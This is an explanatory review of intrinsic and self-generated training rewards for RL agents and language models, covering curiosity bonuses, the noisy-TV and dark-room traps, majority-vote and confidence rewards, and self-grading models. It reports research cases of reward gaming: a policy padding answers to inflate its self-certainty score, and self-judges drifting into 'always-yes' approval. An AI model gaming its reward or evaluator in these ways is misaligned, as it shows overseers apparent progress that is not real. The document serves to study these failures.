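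The agent rarely finished the level, which has four keys and six doors. Each key works only once and the last room is behind two locked doors, so a player has to leave some easier doors shut and save two keys for the end. Opening an easy door brings an immediate reward, and the novelty bonus for saving the keys was too small to outweigh it. Burda and colleagues conclude that the bonus is enough for exploring the consequences of short-term decisions but not for coordinating decisions over a long time.

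As an odd side effect of the bonus, the agent often started playing with dangerous objects once it had collected all the points it could get reliably. For instance, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull. The paper suggests that such moments still count as novel because they are hard to reach and therefore remain rare in the agent's experience.

### The noisy television

If a television in the maze shows random static, the agent can never predict the next picture. A reward for prediction error therefore never runs out, and the agent may stay in front of the screen forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

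Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove a formula that shows exactly what goes wrong. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about how the environment works, and measure surprise as minus the logarithm of the probability that an ideal predictor gave to the next observation. Then

expected surprise = information gained about θ + randomness that remains even if θ is known

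Suppose an agent can toss either of two coins. It knows that the first is fair and that the second has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The first toss of either coin has a surprise of log 2, or about 0.69. For the second coin, all of that surprise is information, because the agent learns which two faces the coin has, and later tosses have no surprise. For the fair coin, all of it is randomness, and every later toss is just as surprising. An agent that maximises surprise will therefore toss the fair coin forever, even though it learns nothing from doing so.

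This also happened in Montezuma's Revenge, without an added television. The simulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so at the border between two rooms, the agent with the next-observation bonus couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across. It ended up going back and forth between the rooms. As a result, it scored 400 points, far fewer than PPO scored without any bonus.

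In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently given enough time. One of the agents used the features from Pathak and colleagues' inverse model. Those features leave out noise unrelated to the agent's actions, but as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out, the noise does depend on the agent's actions when the agent can change the channel.

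An agent rewarded for its errors in predicting a random network's output can still earn a high bonus by watching television, even though the network's output for any given image is fixed. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested this method in a maze where the agent carried the television with it and could watch at any time. Watching television brought the highest bonus, and the agent did no better at the task than PPO without a bonus. A likely reason is that each screen of static is an image the predictor hasn't seen before, so its error stays high.

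### Rewarding progress instead of error

Also in 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for improvements in its predictions instead of for its errors. An agent can't get better at predicting random static, so it gets no reward for watching the television. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) treats improvement as part of what curiosity means in this field, so a bonus for error alone doesn't quite count. Its four requirements are a predictor that can learn, updates to that predictor during the interaction, a reward that comes from the predictor's improvement, and actions that depend on that reward.

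Improvement in an agent's predictions has been hard to measure. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that there was no known way to measure it with a reasonable amount of computation. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use one network to predict the next observation and a second to learn how large the first network's errors were before its latest update. The reward is the second network's estimate of the old error minus the actual new error, with both on a logarithmic scale.

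Suppose in a new corridor the expected old error is 0.40 and the new error is 0.10. The reward is log 0.40 − log 0.10, or about 1.39. In a familiar room, both errors might be 0.01, which gives a reward of 0. In front of the television, both might be around 0.50, and the reward is again about 0. So the agent gets almost no reward for what it already knows or for what it can't learn.

Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, their reward is zero exactly when the predictor has learned nothing. The proof depends on the second network's average, because a comparison with only one earlier version of the predictor can be negative even when the agent has learned something. In noisy versions of a 3D maze and several Atari games, their agent explored more of the maze and got higher game scores than agents with other bonuses.

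Elmoznino and colleagues tried to avoid updating a predictor during exploration. Large sequence models can learn from examples in their input without changing their weights, so comparing a model's predictions with and without an observation shows how much that observation helps. But they prove that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions always equals the information gained about the environment. For instance, seeing that a robot is in a doorway makes its next position easier to predict without teaching the agent anything about how the world works. The method works better when the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as when a scientist chooses a series of independent experiments. In that case, a reward for improving all later predictions approaches the true information gain as the series gets longer.

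### A classifier that learns alongside the policy

In curiosity methods, the predictor predicts what will happen next. In *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), it is a classifier that predicts a label from what the policy has observed, and the policy's reward depends on the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. In one task, the policy moves a small window over a cluttered picture that contains a handwritten digit. The policy should learn to look at the digit, because that lets the classifier recognise it.

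In another task, the agent receives one of 128 labels at random and walks through four rooms, and the classifier guesses the label from where the agent stops. To get a high reward, the agent must learn to stop in a different place for each label, which Li and colleagues count as discovering skills. Unlike the correct labels for the digits, which people supply, these labels are random, so the agent's reward needs no human judgement once an engineer has written the formula.

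Li and colleagues use Singh and colleagues' diagram and put the classifier in the agent's internal environment. They compare the agent to a child who doesn't yet understand words of praise. If the child mistakes praise for criticism, it may stop doing something good.

At the start of training, the classifier's probabilities are close to meaningless. The policy might find the digit and get a low reward, or look at clutter and get a high one. It therefore learns slowly and keeps collecting uninformative views, which are all the classifier has to learn from. To measure the damage, the researchers used a fully trained classifier to compute the reward from the beginning. The policy then learned faster and became more accurate. (They call this "reward hacking", which is not the usual meaning of the term.)

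The usual reward in such systems comes from information theory:

r = log q − log p

Here q is the probability the classifier gives to the right label after seeing the evidence, and p is the label's probability beforehand, 1/128 for each skill. Li and colleagues propose dropping the logarithms and using q − p.

Suppose a perfect classifier would give the right label a probability of 0.10, but the untrained one gives it 0.05. The logarithmic reward is then too low by log 2, or 0.69, and the linear reward by 0.05. The two rewards have different ranges, so their errors should be compared relative to those ranges. For the skills, the logarithmic reward rises from 0 at chance level to 4.85 at certainty, and the linear one from 0 to 0.99, which makes the errors 14 and 5 per cent. If the classifier instead gives 0.90 where the right value is 0.95, the errors are 1 and 5 per cent, so the logarithm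 is the better choice there. The logarithm is worse when probabilities are low, which is mostly early in training, when the classifier is also at its worst.

The logarithm also introduces a bias. Suppose the right value is 0.10 and the classifier gives 0.05 half the time and 0.15 the other half. On average, the linear reward is correct but the logarithmic reward is 0.14 too low, because the logarithm falls more between 0.10 and 0.05 than it rises between 0.10 and 0.15. The policy therefore gets too little reward for observations that the classifier is unsure about. Li and colleagues found that the classifier's errors on the digit task were roughly symmetrical and averaged close to zero, as this example assumes, except at the very beginning of training.

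Their final version sets negative rewards to zero:

r = max(q − p, 0)

The label causes the evidence, so good evidence should rarely make the right label look less likely than chance. If the classifier gives the right label a probability below chance, the error is probably in the classifier.

The researchers compared this reward with a logarithmic one, clipped in the same way, and with a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The clipped linear reward led to the fastest learning and the best final results on the digits and on a third task, in which a humanoid robot walks around a table to count partly hidden objects. On the skills, it far outperformed both alternatives and matched a more complicated method that trains several classifiers and rewards the agent when they disagree.

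Each experiment had only three runs, but another test supports the explanation. When a fully trained classifier supplied the reward on the digit task, all three formulas worked about equally well. The linear reward's advantage therefore seems to come from coping better with a classifier that is still being trained. Li and colleagues see training on human ratings as a related problem, since developers may retrain the reward model along with the policy. They did not test their reward on language models.

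### The dark room

According to some theories, the brain works to minimise surprise. A well-known objection is that an animal with such a brain should go into a dark room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen. Real animals get hungry, so they have a reason to leave, but a language model has none unless its task reward provides one. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, July 2026) describes models that learned to do something very similar to staying in the dark room.

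The main experiments used ALFWorld, a collection of household tasks that an agent carries out by reading and writing text. Success brings a reward of 10 and failure brings 0, and an attempt lasts at most 50 steps. At each step, the model also had to predict a few facts about its next observation, such as where it would be and whether it would see any objects. A program checked the prediction and gave it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The bonus was the change in that score since the previous step, times a coefficient λ of 0.1:

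bonus = λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

Over a whole attempt, these bonuses add up to λ times the difference between the last score and the first, so they can never total more than 0.1, which seems harmless next to a reward of 10. But the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply to these bonuses, despite their similar form, because the score depends on the policy's own predictions.

The trouble comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the reward. Suppose every attempt in a group fails. Let sᵢ be the total change in the prediction score in attempt i, with mean s̄ and standard deviation σ across the group. The total reward of attempt i is then

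Rᵢ = 0 + λsᵢ

The group's mean reward is λs̄ and its standard deviation is λσ, so the advantage is

Aᵢ = (λsᵢ − λs̄) / (λσ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ

The coefficient λ cancels out, so making it smaller doesn't weaken the bonus. Suppose four failed attempts have score changes of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. With λ = 0.1, their rewards are 0.08, 0.04, 0.04 and 0, but their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

If the first attempt had succeeded, its reward would have been 10.08, and the advantages would have been about 1.73, −0.57, −0.57 and −0.58. The bonus would hardly have affected them. It determines the advantages only when all attempts fail, which is common early in training on a difficult task.

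Wang's software made the effect larger because it treated every step of every attempt as a separate sample and pooled up to 200 of them. An advantage can't exceed about 1.7 in a group of four samples, but it can reach about 14 in a group of 200. Wang measured positive and negative advantages of 5 to 9 in size. Pooling also makes the 0.1 limit on the total bonus ineffective, because the algorithm compares changes from one step to the next and never uses the total.

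The model also lost 0.1 for each invalid action. These penalties contribute to the standard deviation, so the coefficient cancels only while the bonus varies much more than the penalties do. To test the prediction, Wang trained models with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and all three models collapsed.

The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. The first column of figures gives the average of the last six checks during training, each on 32 games. The second comes from a more reliable test of the final model on 140 games.

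| Prediction bonus | Division by standard deviation | Success near the end of training | Success in the 140-game test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Yes | No | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No | No | 52.6% | 57.9% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the bonus made little difference. In the control (last row), the model did about as well without it.

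The model's success rate rose to 34.4 per cent by step 25, then fell to zero by step 85. According to Wang, the amplified bonus pulls the policy towards familiar, predictable states, where it succeeds less often. More groups then consist entirely of failures, which gives the bonus still more influence.

Wang replayed a smaller collapsed model next to a healthy one. The collapsed model visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for the healthy model, and repeated its previous action 93 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent. It also made fewer invalid actions and its predictions were perfect, so a developer who monitored only those two measures would have thought it was doing very well.

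Removing the division after the collapse did not help. The model still failed every game at each of the 11 checks over the next 50 steps. By then, all its attempts failed and all its predictions were right, so there were no differences between attempts left to learn from.

Several other experiments point to the same cause. Leaving out groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, although the success rate was only 39.6 per cent. PPO didn't collapse with the same bonus, and neither did two other algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation within a group, but a relative of GRPO that keeps this division did. Khatri and colleagues had found that the division made little difference in their mathematics experiments. The two findings are compatible because their attempts were scored only as right or wrong, so a group of failures contained no small differences to magnify.

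Wang also tried random bonuses that varied as much as the real ones. These lowered success to 23.4 per cent but didn't cause a complete collapse. Amplified noise is harmful, but the policy can't learn to control it in the way it can learn to make its surroundings predictable.

### Learning from meaningless text

A model can learn from predictions without receiving a reward for them. While GRPO continued to train the model on the task reward, Wang added an auxiliary loss that trained it to write the correct description of its next observation, the way language models normally learn to predict text. Some models instead received placebos, which were either descriptions from other steps or random words in the same format. The table shows success near the end of training in three runs.

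| Additional text to learn | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 39.1% | 51.6% |
| Correct descriptions | 69.3% | 63.5% | 50.0% |
| Descriptions from other steps | 76.0% | 60.4% | 48.9% |
| Random words in the same format | 73.4% | 77.6% | 60.9% |

The correct descriptions were no better than the meaningless ones. Random words without the format raised success to 61.5 per cent in a single run. A second pass over the ordinary training data gave 48.9 per cent and random changes to the updates gave 43.2 per cent, so neither extra computation nor noise seems to explain the gain. Wang thinks that learning to write unfamiliar text acts as a regulariser, keeping training from going wrong whatever the text says.

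Without the placebos, readers would naturally have concluded from the first two rows that the model acted better because it had learned how its world works. Wang suggests that some published gains from teaching agents to predict their environment may have the same explanation as this model's improvement, though only similar controls in those systems could settle it.

The result did not hold in every run. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, correct descriptions raised success by 11.0 points in one run and lowered it by 9.9 in another. With a model of 8 billion parameters, two of three runs on correct descriptions ended at zero, while the third reached 85.0 per cent in the 140-game test. The one run with shuffled descriptions reached 79.3 per cent. Correct descriptions may be riskier for the larger model, but there were too few runs to be sure.

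Wang is an independent researcher and the paper's only author. The models trained on about a quarter of the usual amount of experience, most variants had only one run, and all the comparisons used one family of models. The smaller checks were also unreliable. One variant that seemed to match the baseline at 49.5 per cent dropped to 38.6 per cent in the larger test.

The evidence for the collapse is still fairly convincing. The collapse occurred in eleven runs with different model sizes, coefficients and group sizes, it follows from simple algebra, and a fall from about 50 per cent to almost zero is far too large to be chance. It also occurred on WebShop, where the bonus reduced success from 60.4 to 1.0 per cent and removing the division restored it to 59.4. The finding about meaningless text is much less secure, because two runs of the same method could differ by 20 points. To Wang's credit,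 the paper registered many of its predictions before the runs finished and lists the ones that failed. For example, Wang expected the largest model to collapse last, but the 4-billion-parameter model lasted longer.

### Two opposite traps

Agents rewarded for prediction errors are drawn to a television showing random noise, which they can't learn to predict, while agents rewarded for accurate predictions are drawn to a dark room, where nothing changes. In both cases the reward depends on how well the agent predicts, and the agent finds a place where it can earn that reward without learning anything useful.

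The two failures have different causes. The television failure comes from the reward itself, because in a random environment, surprise is highest in front of static. Better optimisation would only lead the agent there sooner. In Wang's experiments, the same bonus was harmless once the algorithm stopped magnifying it, so the failure came from the combination of the reward and the learning algorithm.

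An agent's behavior also depends on which part of it makes the prediction. In a curious agent, a separate network learns to predict well while the policy looks for situations that the network predicts badly, so each makes the other's task harder. In Wang's agent, the policy both writes the predictions and chooses the actions that make them come true, and both tasks become easier if it repeats the same behavior.

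In Wang's setup, rewarding only increases in the prediction score didn't work, with a success rate of 28.1 per cent. Rewarding progress is the usual remedy for the noisy television, but this bonus didn't measure progress in Schmidhuber's sense. It compared predictions about two successive moments, so an agent could keep earning it without learning anything, as long as its score kept falling and rising again. Hou and colleagues instead compare how well a network predicts the same kind of event before and after an update.

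### When prediction rewards have helped

Other recent work shows that rewards for accurate predictions can help language-model agents. According to Wang, *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) succeeded on ALFWorld with a reward for predicting the next state. That reward depends on how close the prediction is in meaning to the actual state, and its developers warn that predicting the exact text "can lead to model collapse". Wang also cites *VAGEN* (2025), which rewards agents that work with images when they reason about their environment, and computes advantages differently. These successes are consistent with Wang's account but don't confirm it, because Wang couldn't measure how much the rewards varied within a group.

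A prediction bonus may have improved performance in one of Wang's own experiments, which used a small artificial world of rooms and devices with hidden rules. Wang could calculate how much of this world's state the predicted facts covered. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus solved 34.3 per cent of the tasks when the facts covered about half of the state, compared with 10.7 per cent for a model trained without it. When the facts covered 90 per cent, the success rate fell back to 10.7 per cent, apparently because the predictions had become too difficult for such a small model. But only the model without the bonus was trained with division by the standard deviation, so some of the gain may have come from removing that division. Wang did not train a model with neither the bonus nor the division in this world.

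## Language models that grade themselves

Wang's model received its bonus for predicting its surroundings, and a program checked each prediction against what happened next. Other researchers have removed this outside check and trained language models on rewards that come entirely from the models' own outputs. This removes the need to collect correct answers, and it might also allow training on problems so hard that nobody has the answers.

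Some of these rewards are statistics, such as how confident the model is in an answer or how often it gives the same one. For others, the model reads an answer and writes a verdict on it, as a human rater would.

### Confidence as a reward

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, turn these probabilities into a measure of confidence. Their method, Intuitor, gives an answer y of T tokens the reward

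self-certainty(y) = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ)

Here pₜ stands for the model's probabilities for token t, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With V tokens in the vocabulary, each term is

KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/V) Σⱼ log(V · pₜ(j))

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 25 per cent, the term is 0. If it gives one token 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, the term is 0.43. At 97 per cent for one token and 1 per cent for each of the others, the term is 2.08. The formula does not use the correct answer to the problem. Zhao and colleagues chose the formula, but the policy network produces all the probabilities in it, so each update to the network also changes the reward function.

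They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 7,500 mathematics problems, using GRPO with different rewards. The table shows its accuracy on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

| Reward during training | GSM8K (maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Match with the correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
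| Match with the model's most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

On mathematics, a model rewarded for self-certainty came within four points of one rewarded for correct answers, and on code it scored higher. Random rewards made the model collapse in the same setup, so the content of the reward mattered. However, some of the gains probably came from learning to give usable answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter version rose from 0.2 to 71.1 per cent on GSM8K, and this seems to be mainly because it had responded to chat prompts with repetitive nonsense before training.

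Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, reward the answers that would change the model's parameters least if it trained on them. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.8 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.5 for Intuitor and 67.1 for training on correct answers. Longer answers tend to score better whatever their quality, so the method corrects for length. Without the correction, answers grew much longer and accuracy collapsed.

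### Agreement as a reward

Another approach is to have the model attempt a problem many times and treat its most common answer as the correct one. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, give attempt i the reward

Rᵢ = 1 if its answer matches the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

TTRL, or test-time reinforcement learning, is so named because the model trains on the test problems, without their answers. In the main experiments, each vote used 64 attempts, and the algorithm trained on 32 of them.

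Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, but lost 1.4 points on a set of hard science questions. This model had apparently memorised part of MATH-500, and it had gained 21 points there from random rewards. Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 48.6 to 63.7 per cent is better evidence for the method, because Llama models had gained little from random rewards.

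At the start of training, the most common answer was correct on only 37 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems, yet 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that a wrong attempt correctly gets a reward of 0 unless it matches the most common answer. Suppose ten attempts at a problem are all wrong, two give the answer 7, and the other eight give eight different numbers. The most common answer is 7, so the other eight attempts correctly receive 0.

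The two incorrect rewards still matter because they are the only positive ones. GRPO gives those two attempts an advantage of 2 and the others −0.5, so the update pushes the model towards the wrong answer, 7. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the loop that can follow, in which rewarding a popular wrong answer increases its share of the vote each round. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field has lacked a formal account of when such votes are reliable.

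### Why the leading answer takes over

The speed of this loop follows from the formula for the best policy under a divergence penalty, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, apply it to the majority-vote reward. Let p be the probability that the model gives the leading answer. That answer has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, so after a full update

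p_new = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Dividing this by 1 − p_new gives the odds:

p_new / (1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

Each full update therefore multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/β), whether that answer is right or wrong. With β = 1, the factor is about 2.72. A leading answer with a probability of 40 per cent has odds of 0.67. After one, two and three updates, its odds rise to 1.81, 4.93 and 13.4, which correspond to probabilities of 64, 83 and 93 per cent.

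The growth compounds because the analysis measures divergence from the current policy, which changes at every step. If the penalty were measured against a frozen copy of the original model, the probability would stop rising at 64 per cent. In practice, a frozen copy may offer little protection, since developers often choose a very small β. Zhao and colleagues used 0.005, at which the factor for a majority-vote reward would be e^200, or about 10^87.

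In practice, each round of training takes one gradient step, which moves the model only part of the way to the best policy. He et al. trained a model on single problems with 1,024 attempts per step. On one problem, the leading answer's share rose from 12.7 per cent at the first step to 39.4 at the tenth, 91.1 at the twentieth and 99.8 at the fiftieth. The theorem assumes that the leading answer never changes, which was true of all four problems they tested. With only eight attempts per vote, a close runner-up could sometimes win. They also extend the analysis to confidence rewards, which likewise strengthen the model's existing preferences.

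Sharpening can raise accuracy a lot without teaching the model any new mathematics. Suppose a model faces ten problems. On six of them, the correct answer is its most common one and comes up 40 per cent of the time. On the other four, a wrong answer is the most common and the correct one comes up 10 per cent of the time. The model's overall accuracy starts at 28 per cent. After complete sharpening, it always gives its most common answer, so it gets the six right and the four wrong, and its accuracy rises to 60 per cent.

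Zuo and colleagues found that accuracy can exceed the share of problems on which the vote was right at the start, which this account rules out. On one benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial votes, so training on some problems must have changed its answers to others.

### Early gains, then collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once using the correct answers and once using majority votes among the model's own answers. At first, training with majority votes produced results as good as or better than training with correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Later in that run, the model's answers became more consistent but less accurate.

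To test whether poor settings were to blame, the researchers tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size, the divergence penalty and the number of attempts for five self-computed rewards. Nearly every setting eventually led to decline. The most stable setting they found lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways:

- Majority vote and self-certainty declined slowly and did not collapse within the first pass.
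- Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers. An answer of 10 tokens with 90 per cent probability each has a total probability of 0.35, while 100 tokens with 95 per cent each have only 0.006.
- Rewarding low average uncertainty per token produced repetition, because a model is very sure of the next word when it copies a sentence it has just written.

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) also questions whether rewarding average self-certainty gives lasting gains and proposes rewards based on comparisons between responses.

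In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using an uncertainty reward instead of majority votes. The model's most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model's initial answer more probable.

Training on one problem could still help with another. The researchers picked six problems on which the best-rewarded attempt was usually wrong and trained the model on each in separate runs. The model began to solve two problems other than the one it was training on, but these were the same two it had learned to solve when trained on them directly. Those two may have been unusually easy to change from wrong to right, so the result doesn't show how often training on one problem helps with another.

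The model stayed stable for all 600 steps with 32 or 128 training problems, but collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same in all three repetitions. Seeing the same problems repeatedly can't have caused the collapse, because the model saw each problem about 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Training on 32 problems improved scores on two competition benchmarks even when almost all the votes were wrong. This makes majority voting fairly safe for adapting a model to a small test set, as Zuo and colleagues had done.

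He and colleagues also found that, across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. A developer could therefore compare candidate models by how long they take to collapse, using less than a fifth of the tokens that full training runs would need.

### One network, many problems

Adding problems can make training unstable, and nearly all the votes can become wrong even when many are right at the start. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, argues that both effects arise because all the problems share one network. If each problem sharpened separately, the first effect shouldn't happen and the second couldn't.

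In Ding's model, every problem has two possible answers, A and B. The model gives A with probability p, and three attempts vote on each problem. The average push towards A from training is then

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

It is positive when A leads and negative when B leads. Each of the N problems has its own parameter, which receives 1/N of the training signal. Another parameter, shared by all the problems, moves them towards the same answer and receives the signal from all of them. In a language model, this shared parameter could be a bias towards short answers or a particular number.

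Suppose a model gives A a probability of 62 per cent on half the problems and gives B 62 per cent on the other half. The effects of the two halves on the shared parameter cancel out. If random noise then shifts the model slightly towards A, it gives A 64 per cent on the first half and B 60 per cent on the second. The push towards A is then 0.065 and the push towards B is 0.048, so the shared parameter moves further towards A and the imbalance grows.

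The opposite happens when the leading answers start at higher percentages. If both halves start at 90 per cent and move to 92 and 88, the push towards A is 0.062 and the push towards B is 0.080, which restores the balance. In this model, the imbalance grows while the leading answers are below about 79 per cent.

Training is therefore a race. Each problem becomes more confident at a speed proportional to 1/N, while the speed of the shared drift doesn't depend on N. With more problems, the drift has longer to grow before confidence stops it. The critical number of problems is roughly

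N_c = 2.6 / (λ²G)

where λ (lambda) measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem, G is larger the less confident the model is at the start, and 2.6 comes from simulations. With λ = 0.1 and leading answers at 62 per cent, G is 0.51 and N_c is about 510. That is close to the size at which He and colleagues saw collapse, but λ was a free choice here, so the resemblance means little. In the simulations, accuracy stayed near 80 per cent below the critical number. Above it, every problem ended up with the same answer and accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the level of chance.

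Ding also trained a small neural network to predict whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. One version was built to reverse its answer when the two halves were swapped, so nothing could push all its answers in the same direction. This version collapsed only when Ding added a shared bias to it.

The experiment is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, but the theory doesn't yet predict collapse reliably. Predictions made from the untrained network were right in 71 per cent of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time. Ding didn't test pretrained language models.

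### Rewarding rare answers

A natural remedy is to add a bonus for unusual answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate how large the bonus must be to prevent collapse, by which they mean that a model gives the same answer on nearly every attempt at a given problem. In Ding's model, by contrast, all the problems end up with the same answer.

Suppose seven of eight attempts give the leading answer and one gives another. An answer given by n attempts gets a bonus of −c log(n/8), with coefficient c. The seven common attempts each get 1 + 0.13c and the rare one gets 2.08c, so the rare answer earns more when c is above 1/log 7, or about 0.51. For G attempts, one of which differs from the rest, the threshold is 1/log(G − 1).

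This assumes that the program adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the program instead divides only the majority-vote reward by its standard deviation (0.33 here) and then adds the bonus, the common answer's lead grows from 1 to about 3. Reversing a collapse then requires a coefficient of about 1.55, and preventing one requires about 1.4.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that half of the initial votes were wrong. Without a bonus, 66 to 79 per cent of the problems they tracked collapsed within 200 steps. When they added a bonus with a coefficient of 0.6 before the division, at most 2 per cent collapsed. When they added the same bonus after the division, 62 to 77 per cent collapsed.

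When trained with a bonus for varied answers, the model solved 71.0 per cent of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 56.1 per cent when trained without it. But a single attempt succeeded only 36.5 per cent of the time, compared with 48.1 per cent without the bonus and 35.4 per cent before training. When a separate model picked the best of 32 attempts, accuracy was highest before training, at 60.3 per cent, and fell to 56.9 per cent after training with the bonus and 52.6 per cent after training without it.

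The bonus also can't correct a wrong vote. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in their model of a single problem, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes how the answers rank, so the answer that led at the start still leads. Correcting a wrong vote requires information that distinguishes right answers from popular ones.

### Judging in words

A model that reads an answer and writes a verdict might supply that information if it is better at spotting mistakes than at avoiding them. Written verdicts also work for letters and summaries, where voting is impossible because no two answers are the same.

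In 2022, the AI company Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a language model applies them. The model first criticises its own answers using a principle, rewrites them and trains on the results. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Developers train a reward model on these choices, much as they would on the choices of human raters. The original version used AI feedback for harmlessness but still relied on people to judge helpfulness.

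*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, used one model to both write answers and grade them. The model, a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, wrote several answers to each prompt and gave each one up to five points according to written criteria. It was then trained on its best and worst answers by direct preference optimisation, and the improved model wrote and graded the answers in the next round. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from about 10 to 20 per cent. Another language model judged these comparisons. Such judges often favour longer answers, and the model's answers had become much longer.

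In both systems, the judge stays fixed while the model trains on the judge's scores. Anthropic's reward model is a separate network, and Yuan and colleagues' model grades a full round of answers before training on them.

### When the author is also the judge

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, studied a model that keeps judging while it learns. Another model first turns each prompt into a checklist. A request for a four-line poem that mentions snow and doesn't rhyme, for example, becomes a checklist of three items. The model being trained writes an answer and then decides, item by item, whether the answer complies. In the simplest version, the reward is the fraction of items it approves:

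R = (number of items approved) / K

where K is the length of the checklist. An answer that meets two of the three requirements should get 2/3.

Dash and colleagues measured progress with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The score of their model, a version of Cohere's Command R7B, fell from 73.9 per cent to 55.1 per cent after 400 steps of judging itself without safeguards. They call this failure "always-yes collapse", because the judge comes to approve almost everything.

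One cause is that a model often fails to recognise the mistakes it is most likely to make, so it may judge other people's answers well and its own badly.

The other cause is that the same weights produce the answers and grade them, so the score can rise without any improvement in the answers. Suppose the answers meet 60 per cent of the requirements, and the judge approves 90 per cent of the requirements that are met and 30 per cent of those that aren't. The average score is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66. If the model learns to meet 70 per cent of the requirements, the score rises to 0.72. But if the answers stay the same and the judge becomes more lenient, approving 95 per cent of the met requirements and 50 per cent of the unmet ones, the score rises to 0.77. Once the judge approves everything, all answers get the same score and the model has nothing left to learn from.

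A separate judge rules out the lenient route because training the author doesn't change the judge. To block it in a shared model, Dash and colleagues combined three measures:

- The judge votes up to eight times on each item, which reduces noise.
- The model also trains as a judge, both on examples with known verdicts and on its own recent answers where the votes were clear.
- A penalty discourages "yes" votes on answers that failed at least one item.

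With all three, the model reached 77.0 per cent after 100 steps. This modest gain depended on outside verdicts, so the model was no longer entirely grading itself. Larger separate judges reached 84.2 and 85.0 per cent, but after 500 steps, so the comparison is uneven.

Separating the judge from the model being trained isn't enough if the judge is poor. When Dash and colleagues used the untrained model as a fixed judge, the trained model scored 73.8 per cent after 200 steps, almost exactly its starting score.

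Zhao and colleagues found a case in which a fixed judge worked worse than one that updated with the policy. When a frozen copy of the original model measured self-certainty, the policy learned after about 100 steps to add a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its self-certainty score while its accuracy collapsed. When the policy's current weights supplied the score, this did not happen and training stayed stable.

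The two findings are compatible. A frozen judge's weaknesses stay fixed, so the policy can learn to exploit them over the course of training. A judge that shares the policy's weights changes as the policy trains, which can remove these weaknesses or create new ones. Self-certainty with shared weights may also just fail more slowly, since He and colleagues saw it decline too.

### Checks that do not depend on the model

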